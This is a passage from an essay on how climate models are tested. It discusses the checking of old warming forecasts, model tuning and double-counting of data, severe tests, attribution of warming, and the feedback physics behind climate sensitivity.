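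Scenario C is a weaker example. Its forcing stopped rising after 2000, but the model kept warming because the simulated oceans were still warming in response to the earlier rise. Dividing that warming by a small change in forcing gives an implied TCR that is too high, whatever the model's physics. Schmidt says the correction "does not work well" in this case. This exception can be tested, though it may sound like special pleading. If it is justified, the same model should do better in scenarios where the forcing kept rising, and it did in both A and B.

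A better objection is that the test is too easy to pass. Manabe's 1970 projection counted as consistent with observations even though it scored only 0.51 per unit of forcing, which means its implied TCR was off by about half. The IPCC's 1990 projection and Hansen's Scenario B also both passed, although the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity was 2.5°C and Hansen's was 4.2°C. Lilley argues that Hausfather and colleagues miscalculated the uncertainty in the observations and made it far too wide. He compares it to a faulty thermometer, which would make almost any forecast of the day's temperature look possible. Pielke had complained in 2008 that Schmidt could not call the projections of 1988, 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 all correct, because they disagreed with one another.

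Some of that disagreement comes from the different emissions the modellers assumed, and the correction removes that part. The rest is real, and about 30 years of temperatures were not enough to settle it. The comparison can reject a sensitivity of 0.8°C but can't reliably distinguish 2.5°C from 4.2°C. It can therefore falsify the claim that there will be very little warming, but much of the dispute among mainstream scientists falls within its margin of error.

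Climate scientists have also counted the overshoot against Hansen's model. RealClimate (2009) compared Scenario B's trend of 0.26°C per decade with an observed 0.19, took 10 per cent off the projected trend for excess forcing, and scaled down the model's sensitivity accordingly:

4.2 × 0.19 / (0.26 × 0.9) ≈ 3.4°C

The margin of error was about 1°C either way. The estimate treats the mismatch as evidence that the model was too sensitive, as Pielke had asked modellers to do.

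None of this makes the original forecasts more useful to someone who had to plan around them. Forcing in the IPCC's 1990 projection grew 55 per cent faster than it did in reality, so a planner who relied on the projection would have expected too much warming even if its physics had been perfect.

### McKitrick's criticism

The economist Ross McKitrick, later a co-author of the Department of Energy's report, called the paper "interesting and valuable" but rejected its conclusion about the models. He argued first that natural events had made the warming since 1988 look steeper, because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world near the start of the period and El Niño warmed it near the end. When he removed the estimated effects of volcanoes and El Niño from one temperature record, the trend fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade. Scenarios A and B warmed significantly faster than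 this adjusted trend, and only Scenario C matched it.

On McKitrick's figures, Scenario B warmed by 0.28°C per decade. After the 27 per cent correction for forcing, that rate is only about 10 per cent above the raw observed trend, but nearly 50 per cent above his adjusted one. However, he found no statistically significant difference between the raw and adjusted trends. Hansen had also included volcanic eruptions in Scenarios B and C, so McKitrick removed volcanic cooling from the observations but not from the projections.

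His second argument is statistical. Human forcing accumulates because each year's emissions add to what is already in the air, and statisticians call a series that builds up like this "integrated". The simplest example is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Two unrelated random walks often appear strongly related in an ordinary regression. McKitrick's tests suggested that forcing was integrated but that temperature fluctuated around a trend. If so, regressing temperature on forcing to get an implied TCR can produce a result that looks much more precise than it is.

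He reran the regressions for the later projections using year-to-year changes instead of levels. The models' implied TCRs still did not differ significantly from the observed ones, but the confidence intervals for the observed values were so wide that they included zero and negative numbers. He concluded that the data covered too short a period to give valid estimates. If he is right, this test supports neither the models nor the claim that they run hot.

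McKitrick also reported mistakes in the paper's mathematical appendix, but did not think any important result depended on them. Hausfather promised to correct the mistakes.

Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022), in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, did not address McKitrick's post but answered an objection of the same kind. A regression between integrated series is reliable if the series are "cointegrated", meaning that some combination of them does not wander. If temperature equals a constant times forcing, plus fluctuations that die away, then subtracting the forcing term leaves only the fluctuations, and a regression with enough data will estimate the constant accurately. Cummins and colleagues proved that temperature behaves this way if it responds to forcing according to a standard energy-balance equation. They then compared observed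 global temperature with the output of 13 CMIP6 models and found no sign that the assumptions failed.

Their proof assumes that forcing drives temperature, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that. In the 2023 preprint *Temperature Trends, Climate Attribution and the Nonstationarity Question*, McKitrick, Vogelsang and Christy continued to argue that temperature fluctuates around a trend, if the trend is allowed to change once. But a few decades of annual temperatures are weak evidence for either kind of series, and McKitrick himself considers the same data too short to estimate TCR. The physical reason for expecting temperature to follow forcing is much stronger than either statistical result. McKitrick's criticism is more convincing as a warning that 30 years of data give only a rough estimate of TCR.

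McKitrick pointed instead to a graph in the paper's supplement, which shows that most of the old projections overestimated future carbon dioxide, and he blamed the IPCC for exaggerating emissions. The Department of Energy's report used the same graph in 2025, and Hausfather objected in Skeptical Science's *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research* that the report ignored the paper's main finding. He added that the oldest models tended to underestimate total forcing, because most of those published before the mid-1980s included carbon dioxide but no other greenhouse gases.

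### Right answers from offsetting errors

That omission helps explain some of the early successes. Several modellers of the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere warms at once to match any forcing, with no delay while the oceans take up heat, so their models warmed too much per unit of forcing. They also left out methane and other gases, which made the forcing grow too slowly and partly cancelled the first error. Nic Lewis, a critic of high estimates of climate sensitivity, calculated that total forcing since 1970 had grown more than 50 per cent faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. He argued that a model that used only carbon dioxide and still got the warming right must have had a TCR more than 50 per cent too high.

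Mitchell's projection fits this description well, since its skill of 0.41 per unit of forcing implies a transient climate response nearly 60 per cent above the observed one. John Sawyer of the UK Met Office predicted 0.6°C of warming between 1969 and 2000, and the recorded warming was 0.51 to 0.56°C, but Schmidt calls his success "somewhat fortuitous".

The geochemist Wally Broecker made a riskier forecast in 1975, predicting that the cooling many scientists then saw in the records would give way to pronounced warming within about a decade. Kummer had complained that anybody could forecast more warming by extending the existing trend, but Broecker forecast a reversal. But his model left out the ocean's delaying effect on warming, and his forecast of the carbon dioxide concentration for 2016 was 20 parts per million too high. In 2017 he published an article titled *When climate change predictions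 are right for the wrong reasons*.

Offsetting errors weaken the evidence for a particular transient climate response. They have much less effect on the evidence that carbon dioxide warms the planet substantially, because Broecker's and Sawyer's forecasts would both have been badly wrong if it did not.

### A weak baseline and a single variable

"No change" is a fairer baseline for the early forecasts than for recent ones, which can beat it easily because the warming is already obvious. In the early 1970s, extending the apparent cooling would have given a worse forecast than "no change". Even in 1988, the temperature record gave more reason to assume "no change" than to extend the latest trend, because the trends of 1880–1910 and 1910–1940 had both ended abruptly. *Skill and uncertainty in climate models* (Hargreaves, 2010) gave Hansen's 1988 forecast a skill of 0.56 against the "no change"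 baseline.

By 2001, however, a forecaster could simply have extended the recent warming trend of roughly 0.2°C per decade. The world then warmed by 0.17°C per decade between 2001 and 2017 in the record McKitrick used. The IPCC's 2001 projection was almost exactly right, but extending the trend would have come close, so the projection's skill score of 0.81 is weak evidence for the models behind it. Climate models can also be less accurate than simple statistical methods over shorter periods. Suckling and Smith (2013) tested a set of ten-year simulations and found them not significantly more skillful than a forecast based on past temperature changes.

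Global average temperature is also only one of the things models project. Hausfather and colleagues chose it because it has one of the longest and most accurate records and because early modellers usually reported it. Some of the successful models of the 1970s had no ocean circulation and only rudimentary clouds, so a model can evidently match global temperature without getting these right. A modern model's success on global temperature is therefore little evidence that its projections of regional rainfall are accurate. Hargreaves and Annan trust a few other broad predictions, such as greater warming over land than over sea and at high latitudes than in the tropics. They found little evidence that models can be trusted for particular regions or for changes from one year or decade to the next.

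### The old forecasts in 2025

Hausfather and colleagues ended their comparison at 2017 because their forcing estimates ended there. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* now extends the temperature comparison for Hansen's projections to the end of 2025. Since 1984 the world has warmed by 0.23°C per decade, compared with 0.35 in Scenario A, 0.29 in Scenario B and 0.15 in Scenario C. Scenario B now overstates the warming rate by about 26 per cent, which gives a skill of about 0.74 before any correction for forcing. The earlier figure of 54 per cent is not strictly comparable because it started from 1988, but the observed trend since 1988 has also risen.

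The blog post *How Well Has Hansen's 1988 Climate Model Performed?* (2025) averages six temperature datasets and puts the warming trend since 1988 at 0.225°C per decade. It calculates that actual greenhouse forcing reached about 88 per cent of Scenario B's and reduces the projected warming in proportion, which gives 0.233°C per decade, close to the observed trend. This correction is rougher than Hausfather and colleagues' because it leaves out aerosols.

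The new data also raise the climate sensitivity implied by Hansen's overshoot. Repeating RealClimate's 2009 calculation with the 2025 trends and the same 10 per cent correction for forcing gives about 3.7°C instead of 3.4°C. The difference is well within the margin of error, and some of the recent acceleration in warming may be internal variability.

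## Reproducing the past: hindcasts, tuning and severe tests

The forecasts old enough to check came from older models. The models behind today's projections are only a few years old, so scientists test them mainly with hindcasts. They start a model in the nineteenth century, feed in the historical forcings and compare the simulated climate with the recorded one. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, describes the usual result for global temperature. Runs that include greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural forcings follow the record closely, while runs with natural forcings alone show much less warming than thermometers recorded.

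A hindcast is a weaker test than a forecast, because the people who built the model knew the answer. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose you think a model is as likely as not to be adequate for projecting global temperature. An adequate model would match a certain set of data with probability 0.8, and an inadequate one with probability 0.2. If the model matches, your credence should rise from 0.5 to 0.8:

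0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the modellers would instead have kept adjusting any model, good or bad, until it matched, both probabilities are 1 and your credence stays at 0.5. Real tuning lies between these cases, so the value of a hindcast depends on what modellers adjust and how much those adjustments can improve the match.

### How modellers tune

In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), climate modellers themselves, describe how tuning is done. Modellers may first adjust a single parameterisation in a model of one column of air. Then they adjust the atmosphere, ocean and land separately, for example by running the atmosphere over observed sea temperatures. Finally, they join these parts and adjust the combined model.

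Modellers' main target in tuning is the balance between the energy the planet receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. An error of 1 watt per square metre typically makes the simulated planet 0.5 to 1.5°C too warm or too cold. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre, but that figure is uncertain by several watts, so a modeller can remove a 1-watt error by changing the clouds' effect by 5 per cent. One way is to change how fast ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so the simulated planet absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space.

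Getting the average temperature right in this way does not guarantee the right amount of warming when greenhouse gases increase. Some groups also aim to match the observed warming. Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres in 2014. About 35 per cent rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, and 30 per cent said they did not consider it at all. Hourdin and colleagues doubt that anyone can ignore the record completely, because a group can improve its match by leaving a parameter alone once the warming looks right, or by leaving out a new process that would worsen the match.

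Outsiders have had trouble finding out how each group tuned its model. The fifth phase of CMIP, which supplied simulations for the IPCC's 2013 assessment, did not require groups to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as tinkering that didn't merit a paper, and may also have worried that critics would use the details against them. Gavin Schmidt (2016), in *Tuning in to climate models*, denied that fear had kept modellers quiet, but agreed that the details had been hard to collect and compare. In a comment on his post, Julia Hargreaves counted 22 papers in the journal *Geoscientific Model Development* that mentioned tuning in their abstracts, only six of them from before 2015. American centres then published a joint account of their methods. The blog post *practice and philosophy of climate* (2017) describes those methods as rather ad hoc tuning by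 hand.

The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg has been unusually open about tuning its climate model. In 2020 its modellers Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner explained how they had lowered the model's climate sensitivity from about 3.5 to 3°C to improve its match with twentieth-century warming. Critics therefore know to discount that match when they assess the model.

Most groups have evidently not forced their models to fit. Schmidt points out that the models in CMIP's fifth phase simulated from 0.25 to 1.17°C of warming between 1900 and 1999, a spread far too wide to result from precise tuning.

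### What a good match can hide

Modellers who do aim for the observed warming can reach it in more than one way. In the formula used earlier to correct old forecasts, warming equals F/(λ + κ), where F is the forcing, λ is heat lost to space and κ is heat taken up by the oceans. A model can therefore produce the right amount of warming with the correct forcing and response, or with too strong a response and too little forcing. The second combination is easy to produce by accident because the cooling effect of aerosols is so uncertain.

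Two imaginary models both have κ = 0.7. The first has λ = 1.3 and a past forcing of 1.7 watts per square metre, so it warms by 1.7/2.0 = 0.85°C. The second has λ = 0.7, but its aerosols reflect more sunlight and reduce the forcing to 1.19, so it also warms by 1.19/1.4 = 0.85°C. No comparison with past global warming could distinguish them. If the forcing then rises to 4 watts per square metre in both models, as greenhouse gases build up and the aerosols disappear, the first warms by 2.0°C and the second by 2.9°C. Their equilibrium climate sensitivities are about 2.8 and 5.3°C.

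In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found signs of this kind of compensation in real models. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have weaker forcing, so their simulations of past warming differed less than one would expect. Hourdin and colleagues think some groups may have tuned their models to the warming record, knowingly or not, although the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

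Other measurements can limit the compensation. A model at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols cooled the planet strongly through their effect on clouds. After the laboratory settled on a final version, researchers found they could get more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn into rain at a smaller size. But observations of real clouds did not support a size that small.

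### Accuracy and severity

A closer match to the record need not mean a better-tested model if modellers can achieve that match for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Joel Katzav made this argument in a 2011 article, long extracts of which appear in Judith Curry's *Should we assess climate model predictions in light of severe tests?* The IPCC's fourth assessment, in 2007, had based its confidence in models on their physics and on their skill in simulating present and past climate. Katzav objected that the accuracy of a model's simulations does not show how severely the model has been tested. Following Popper, he called a test severe if the model is likely to fail it, given what we know apart from the model.

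He gives the example of the models behind the 2007 assessment, which already simulated the warming of the late twentieth century well. Anyone building a model for the next assessment could expect it to do the same, so another success would show little. But the 2007 models did not simulate the warming of the late 1930s and early 1940s well, so that period would test a new model more severely.

Katzav also thought that demanding severe tests would show how mature climate science is. Because of Duhem's problem, a failed test counts against the prediction itself only if scientists have independently established the other assumptions, and a mature science has established more of them.

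A good test should be hard for an inadequate model to pass and fairly easy for an adequate one. The 1940s warming may be hard for both, however, because some of it may have been internal variability. A model started in 1850 produces its own fluctuations, which coincide with the real ones only by chance. An adequate model might therefore have only a 0.3 probability of matching the period, compared with 0.2 for an inadequate one. A match would then be surprising, but it would raise a credence of 0.5 in the model's adequacy only to 0.6.

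### Using the same data twice

Contrary to many climate scientists, Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that data used to tune a model can also support it. In their Bayesian account, every setting of a model's parameters is a separate hypothesis. Tuning compares these hypotheses with the data, and data that favour one setting over another confirm it in the ordinary way.

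Their more controversial claim is that the same data can also favour one whole model over another. The probability of the data under a model is then an average over all its settings, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. Suppose that models A and B each have four equally plausible settings, and that the observed record has these probabilities under them:

| Model | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Average |
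|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Tuning selects setting 1 for both models, and the tuned models fit the record equally well. But the record was twice as probable under A, because most versions of A would have come reasonably close to it, whereas B needed one particular setting. Someone who began undecided between the two should therefore give A a probability of about 0.67.

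Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who compared simple climate models with and without natural forcings (volcanoes and the sun) against past temperatures. Harvey and Kaufmann tried a range of values for climate sensitivity and for aerosol forcing, which they initially allowed to vary between 0 and −3 watts per square metre. The versions that best fitted the data all included natural forcings and had an aerosol forcing weaker than −1.5. The same temperature data had narrowed the estimate of aerosol forcing and counted against the models without natural forcings.

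The philosopher John Worrall took a stricter view, arguing that data used to work out the details of a theory support the detailed version but not the general theory behind it. Steele and Werndl reply that this is true if scientists have already accepted the general theory, but not if they are still choosing between two such theories. Mathias Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, defended a compromise he called "weak predictivism", the view that successful predictions confirm a model more than the data it was tuned to fit do, but only under certain conditions.

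Steele and Werndl themselves later found, in *Model Tuning in Climate Science* (2016), that the rule partly holds under cross-validation, a statistical method that tunes a model on some of the data and tests it on the rest. In *Model-Selection Theory* (2018), they still judged the usual intuitions about double-counting too crude.

Their Bayesian argument is sound, but modellers can seldom apply it to the models behind the main projections. To calculate the average in the table, they have to run the settings that fit badly as well as the one that fits best. Harvey and Kaufmann could do this because their models were simple. A full climate model runs too slowly for that, and a group that tunes by hand tries only a few settings. Outsiders then see one good match and cannot tell whether the model resembles A or B, so they can reasonably give it little credit for matching data used in tuning.

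Modelling centres could help by submitting several versions of each model, tuned in different ways. The statistician Daniel Williamson has proposed this, and Schmidt agreed. Williamson and colleagues have also proposed that climate modellers adopt history matching, which rules out parameter values that give unacceptable results instead of searching for the best value. The remaining versions show how much the parameters can vary while the model still fits the data acceptably.

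All this concerns the choice between models that somebody has specified. It is harder to say how much a match with the data should raise our confidence in a model by itself. That depends on how probable the data would be if every model anyone has thought of were wrong. Steele and Werndl doubt that anyone can calculate that probability. Some climate scientists also argue that the future climate will be unlike anything on record, so past data may be of little use in identifying which models will predict it correctly. Keeping separate data for tuning and testing would not solve either problem.

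### Evidence of different kinds

Lloyd answers the worry about tuning by arguing that models match many observations besides global temperature. They reproduce large-scale patterns of rainfall, wind and ocean currents, the seasonal advance and retreat of the monsoons, and some features of ancient climates. Modellers might tune a model to match one or two of these, but the variables depend on one another, so an adjustment that improves the match to one is liable to disturb others unpredictably.

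Lloyd's best example is the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. In 2003 Ben Santer and colleagues found that simulated changes in its height matched observations well when the model included human influences, but poorly when it included only natural forcings. Lloyd says that tuning could not explain this success, because modellers do not use changes in tropopause height when they develop a model.

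Lloyd also appeals to the philosopher Branden Fitelson's result that two independent pieces of evidence confirm a hypothesis more strongly than either does alone. In the example that opened this section, a match was four times as probable for an adequate model as for an inadequate one. A second, independent match of the same strength would raise the combined ratio to 16 and the credence from 0.8 to 0.94. If the second match followed automatically from the first, the credence would stay at 0.8.

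Tropopause height is an intermediate case. The tropopause rises when the lower atmosphere warms, so tuning a model to surface warming makes it more likely to reproduce the rise. But the tropopause also rises when the stratosphere cools, and adding greenhouse gases cools the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would not.

Persistent errors in models support Lloyd's claim that tuning has limits. In the real Pacific, heavy tropical rain falls mainly in one band north of the equator, but many models produce a second band to the south. Modellers have known about this error for years and have not been able to tune it away. Hourdin and colleagues add that adjusting a model to improve the month-to-month variation of tropical rainfall often makes its average climate worse. Climate models have many adjustable parameters, but physical laws connect their effects. This makes von Neumann's elephant, which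 Gerlich and Tscheuschner used to suggest that modellers could fit anything, a poor comparison.

### How much of the warming people caused

In 2013 Katzav applied a similar standard to the claim that human activity caused more than half of the warming since 1950. The IPCC rated this claim "extremely likely" that year, meaning a probability of at least 95 per cent. Katzav used the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, in which data are good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. By Parker's summary, Katzav concluded that scientists had not done enough to rule out greenhouse gases having caused somewhat less than half of the warming, with internal variability and other factors contributing more than scientists supposed. Katzav conceded that there might be good evidence for the weaker claim that people caused some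 of the warming.

His objection concerns the method scientists use to separate the causes. A brighter sun would warm the upper atmosphere more, whereas carbon dioxide traps heat lower down, so the two leave different patterns, or "fingerprints", even if they raise the global average temperature equally. In *Calibrating Statistical Tools* (2022), Corey Dethier explains that researchers looking for a fingerprint give most weight to data where they expect a strong signal and little internal variability. Both expectations usually come from climate models. If the models understate that variability, researchers can mistake natural warming for human-caused warming.

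Better statistics solve only part of this problem. Dethier cites one estimate that, to measure the pattern of variability reliably, researchers would need at least 10 to 100 times more data than they normally have. Researchers have found ways to reduce the distortion this shortage causes, but no statistical technique can correct a model whose oceans fluctuate too little.

In the comments under Mayo's *Slides from the Boston Colloquium for Philosophy of Science* (2017), a reader objected that severe testing is impossible in climate science because we have only one Earth. Mayo answered that a severe test requires knowing what would have happened if the claim were false, which scientists often work out by simulation, and that it does not require repeating history. This is a good answer in general, but in climate science the simulations come from the models whose variability Katzav questioned.

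Schmidt calculated in 2013 that the chance of humans having caused less than half the warming was under 0.02 per cent. But he started from the IPCC's uncertainty range, so he assumed what Katzav disputed. Parker gives better reasons for accepting that humans caused at least half. One of the three main studies in the IPCC's latest assessment relied less on climate models, and it agreed with the others that human activity accounts for roughly all the warming since the late nineteenth century. Estimates based on the physics of forcing gave a similar answer. For humans to have caused less than half, all these estimates would have to be far too high. Katzav identified a gap in the testing, but the estimates are now far enough above half that a moderate error in estimating internal variability would not overturn the conclusion.

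### Adequate for what purpose

Every climate model misrepresents something, so nobody can confirm a model as a whole. Parker argued in 2009 that scientists should ask instead whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Steele and Werndl's example of such an adequacy claim is that a model can predict the change in average surface temperature over the next 50 years to within 0.5°C under a given emissions scenario. That claim could turn out false, whereas "the model resembles the climate" is too vague to test.

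Which errors matter depends on what a model is used for. Simulated temperatures are wrong by several degrees in many regions, though models simulate changes in temperature much better. The regional errors count heavily against a model judged by its overall likeness to the climate, but for projecting global warming they matter only if whatever causes them also affects the rate of warming. Some scientists fear that it does, because the errors may come from missing processes that will matter more in a hotter climate. A model's successes need the same scrutiny, since its accuracy on past rainfall supports its temperature projections only if scientists understand how the two are connected.

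Lloyd thinks Parker's standard is too strict. She objects that Parker treats confirmation as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees, and concentrates on tasks that models do badly, such as detailed regional projections. Lloyd thinks models deserve a good deal of trust as accounts of how the global climate works. The two views are compatible, because a model can deserve trust on global temperature but very little on rainfall in one valley.

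In *Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections* (2017), Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn observed that scientists routinely measure how well models fit past data but seldom explain what a given degree of fit implies about projections. In their view, fit, agreement with other models and support from background knowledge such as established physics each give some reason for confidence, but even together they do not guarantee that a model is adequate for long-term projections. Anyone who relies on a hindcast therefore has to explain why the processes that produced the match will still govern the climate in the projected period.

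Judging models by their purpose could let a defender excuse any failure by saying afterward that the model was never meant for that use. Modelers can prevent this by stating the purpose, and the accuracy it requires, before the test.

### The last ice age

Scientists can use ancient climates to test models under conditions far outside the thermometer record. About 21,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, carbon dioxide was roughly two-thirds of its pre-industrial level and ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. Scientists estimate the temperature at that time from chemical and biological traces in sediments and ice. In 2020 Jessica Tierney and colleagues put the global average at 6.1°C below the pre-industrial level, with a 95 per cent range of 5.7 to 6.5°C.

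CESM2, a prominent American model, failed this test badly, even though everyone involved already knew roughly how cold the ice age had been. When Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it under ice-age conditions in 2021, it cooled by more than 11°C. They traced the excess cooling to the way the model's clouds responded to temperature. CESM2 was one of several recent models with unusually high equilibrium climate sensitivity, in its case above 5°C, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that a value this high was incompatible with the ice-age evidence.

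Duhem's problem arises here too, since the reconstruction or the assumed ice-age forcings could be at fault rather than the model. But the gap of about 5°C is many times the reconstruction's stated margin of error, and an earlier version of the same model simulated much less cooling.

In 2022 Zhu and colleagues removed most of the excess cooling by lifting an unjustified limit on the number of ice crystals in clouds and calculating the clouds' behaviour in shorter time steps. The revised model had a sensitivity of about 4°C, and its aerosols affected clouds about 20 per cent less. It still simulated twentieth-century warming well because, as with the two imaginary models, the lower sensitivity and weaker aerosol cooling largely offset each other. The error showed up in the ice age simulation because there were no industrial aerosols then to offset it.

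The repair meets Popper's standard better than blaming the data would have, because the limit on ice crystals was physically unjustified regardless of what the ice age was like. But Zhu and colleagues used the ice age to choose the changes, so the revised model deserves less credit for matching it. A warmer ancient climate would test the new version better and would also be more like the future. In *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement?*, Williams and Grant (2024) use two warm periods, the Pliocene and the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, to argue that climate sensitivity is no longer a good measure for comparing models. If a model's response to carbon dioxide depends on how warm the planet already is, an error of 5°C in an ice age does not translate directly into an error for 2100.

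## Confidence from physical mechanisms

CESM2 matched the warming of the twentieth century even though its clouds were wrong, so a good match by itself is limited evidence. Scientists also expect warming because they can calculate roughly how much doubling carbon dioxide should warm the planet by tracing heat from the ground to space. They can check most steps of that calculation without running a full climate model. This lets them inspect several steps one at a time, as a watchmaker inspects wheels, which Duhem thought a physicist could not do.

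### From infrared absorption to 3°C

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation at wavelengths that physicists have measured precisely in the laboratory. The ground emits infrared at those wavelengths, but the gas absorbs it. The heat that escapes to space comes from higher, colder air, which radiates less. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat escapes, where the air is colder still, so less heat leaves the planet.

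*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) quantifies this step and the later ones. Calculations that go through the infrared spectrum line by line show that doubling carbon dioxide cuts the escaping heat by 2.9 watts per square metre, and different computer codes agree closely. Within a few months the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, cools and sends out less heat, which cuts the escaping heat by a further 0.9. The total of 3.8 is uncertain by about 10 per cent, and errors in the spectral data contribute less than 1 per cent. Clouds and air temperatures also adjust before the surface has warmed. Scientists can estimate the global effect of these adjustments only with climate models. It adds 0.2, which brings the forcing to 4.0. Many older calculations use 3.7.

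The planet then warms until it sheds enough extra heat to balance the forcing. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so each degree of warming adds about

4εσT³ ≈ 4 × 0.61 × (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) × 288³ ≈ 3.3 watts per square metre

Here T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant, and ε is the share of the surface's radiation that the planet as a whole sends to space. Climate models, which allow for differences from place to place, give 3.2, and satellite observations broadly agree. Dividing the older forcing by this figure gives the warming if nothing else changed:

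3.7 / 3.2 ≈ 1.2°C

Anyone who expects less warming than this has to explain what in the rest of the climate would dampen it, or what would amplify it if they expect 3°C. The table starts from the newer forcing of 4.0 and subtracts each feedback from λ, the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming, using the central estimates of Sherwood and colleagues.

| Step | Change in λ | λ after this step | Warming from doubled CO₂ | Main support |
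|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedbacks | – | 3.20 | 1.25°C | Laboratory physics, satellite checks |
| Water vapour and upper-air warming | −1.15 ± 0.15 | 2.05 | 1.95°C | Thermodynamics, observed humidity, models |
| Ice and snow | −0.30 ± 0.15 | 1.75 | 2.29°C | Observed seasonal and yearly changes, models |
| Clouds | −0.45 ± 0.33 | 1.30 | 3.08°C | Satellites, fine-scale simulations, models with parameterised clouds |

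Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, and because water vapour is a greenhouse gas, any increase in it amplifies the warming. Theory alone doesn't settle whether the amount of vapour will increase, since air need not take up all the vapour it can hold. But observations across seasons, years and decades show that relative humidity changes little as temperature changes, so the amount of vapour rises with temperature. If relative humidity had fallen enough to keep the amount constant, there would be no such feedback.

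The same row of the table includes an opposing effect. Air high above the tropics warms more than the surface and so gives off extra heat. Christy's 2008 test is relevant to this effect because it found less warming at that height than the models had projected. The discrepancy has a limited effect on the total because upper air that warms less also gains less water vapour, and the two errors largely cancel.

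For ice and snow, satellite observations of year-to-year changes and climate models both give a feedback near 0.3. Sherwood and colleagues still doubled the uncertainty because some models leave out the trees that hide snow, and because the observed loss of ice from 1979 to 2008 suggests a larger value.

Clouds are the least certain step and depend most on parameterisations. The response of high clouds is fairly simple physics. They rise as the atmosphere warms, so their tops stay at nearly the same temperature and radiate little more heat than before, even though the surface is warmer. Satellites have observed them rising in warm years. The response of low clouds over tropical oceans is harder to work out. Researchers study them with satellites and with simulations whose grid points are only about 10 metres apart, fine enough to compute the air motions that a climate model has to parameterise.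 Both methods indicate that these clouds amplify warming, but even the fine simulations use simplified formulas for cloud droplets and take their large-scale conditions from climate models.

This uncertainty matters because λ is already small before clouds are included. Moving the cloud feedback one standard deviation either way changes the final warming from 3.1°C to 2.5 or 4.1°C. To reduce the warming to 1.5°C with the other steps unchanged, clouds would have to raise λ by about 0.9 instead of lowering it by 0.45, which is about four standard deviations from the central estimate.

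A person could list these feedbacks by hand but would struggle to add up their effects across a whole planet. Parker describes climate models as bookkeeping devices for this job, a role the meteorologist Ed Lorenz foresaw in 1970. Parker also credits the models with moving climate science beyond qualitative speculation about causes.

### Cooling above, warming below

The same physics predicts that the surface will warm while the stratosphere cools, a pattern that most rival explanations of warming do not predict. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published results from a model of a single column of air, in which doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by 2.36°C and cooled the stratosphere. Stronger sunlight should have warmed the whole column, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' diagram of their results, *Carbon dioxide heats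 the atmosphere* (2021).

Near the ground, extra carbon dioxide traps heat coming from below. The stratosphere gets much of its heat from sunlight absorbed by ozone, and extra carbon dioxide there mainly helps it radiate that heat away. The Invading Sea (2025), a news site, adds that El Niño does not cool the stratosphere, so the combination of surface warming and stratospheric cooling counts against internal variability of that kind as the cause of the warming.

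Manabe and Wetherald made their prediction more than a decade before the continuous satellite record began. Weather balloons and satellites later showed the lower atmosphere warming and the lower stratosphere cooling somewhat. According to Physics World's *Climate change fingerprint is identified in the upper atmosphere*, Manabe had predicted the strongest cooling above 25 kilometres, where most balloons burst and the early satellite datasets were inconsistent. Better satellite data have since shown the predicted cooling at those heights.

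Like carbon dioxide, ozone loss cools the stratosphere, and industrial chemicals destroyed some of the ozone there in the late twentieth century. Manabe and Wetherald had calculated the effects of ozone changes and of a brighter sun, as the British climate scientist John Mitchell (not the Mitchell who made the 1970 forecast) explains in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*. But ozone loss cannot account for the warming at the surface.

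If governments cut emissions sharply, the results may provide a further test. Internal variability and the oceans' slow response would make the effect on surface temperature hard to see at first, but *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* projects a much quicker response in the stratosphere.

### Three kinds of evidence on sensitivity

Stratospheric cooling helps identify the cause of the warming but reveals little about its size, because the cooling would look much the same whether doubled carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 1.5 or 4.5°C. To estimate the size, Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence on feedbacks with the warming observed since the nineteenth century and reconstructions of ancient climates, some colder than today's and some warmer. Their estimate is of a quantity closely related to equilibrium climate sensitivity, defined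 by the first 150 years of warming after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide.

They used a Bayesian method. For each possible value of λ, they multiplied its probability given the feedback evidence by the probabilities of the historical record and the ancient temperatures if that value were true. A value therefore ends up with a low probability if it is nearly impossible given one kind of evidence, even if it fits the other two well.

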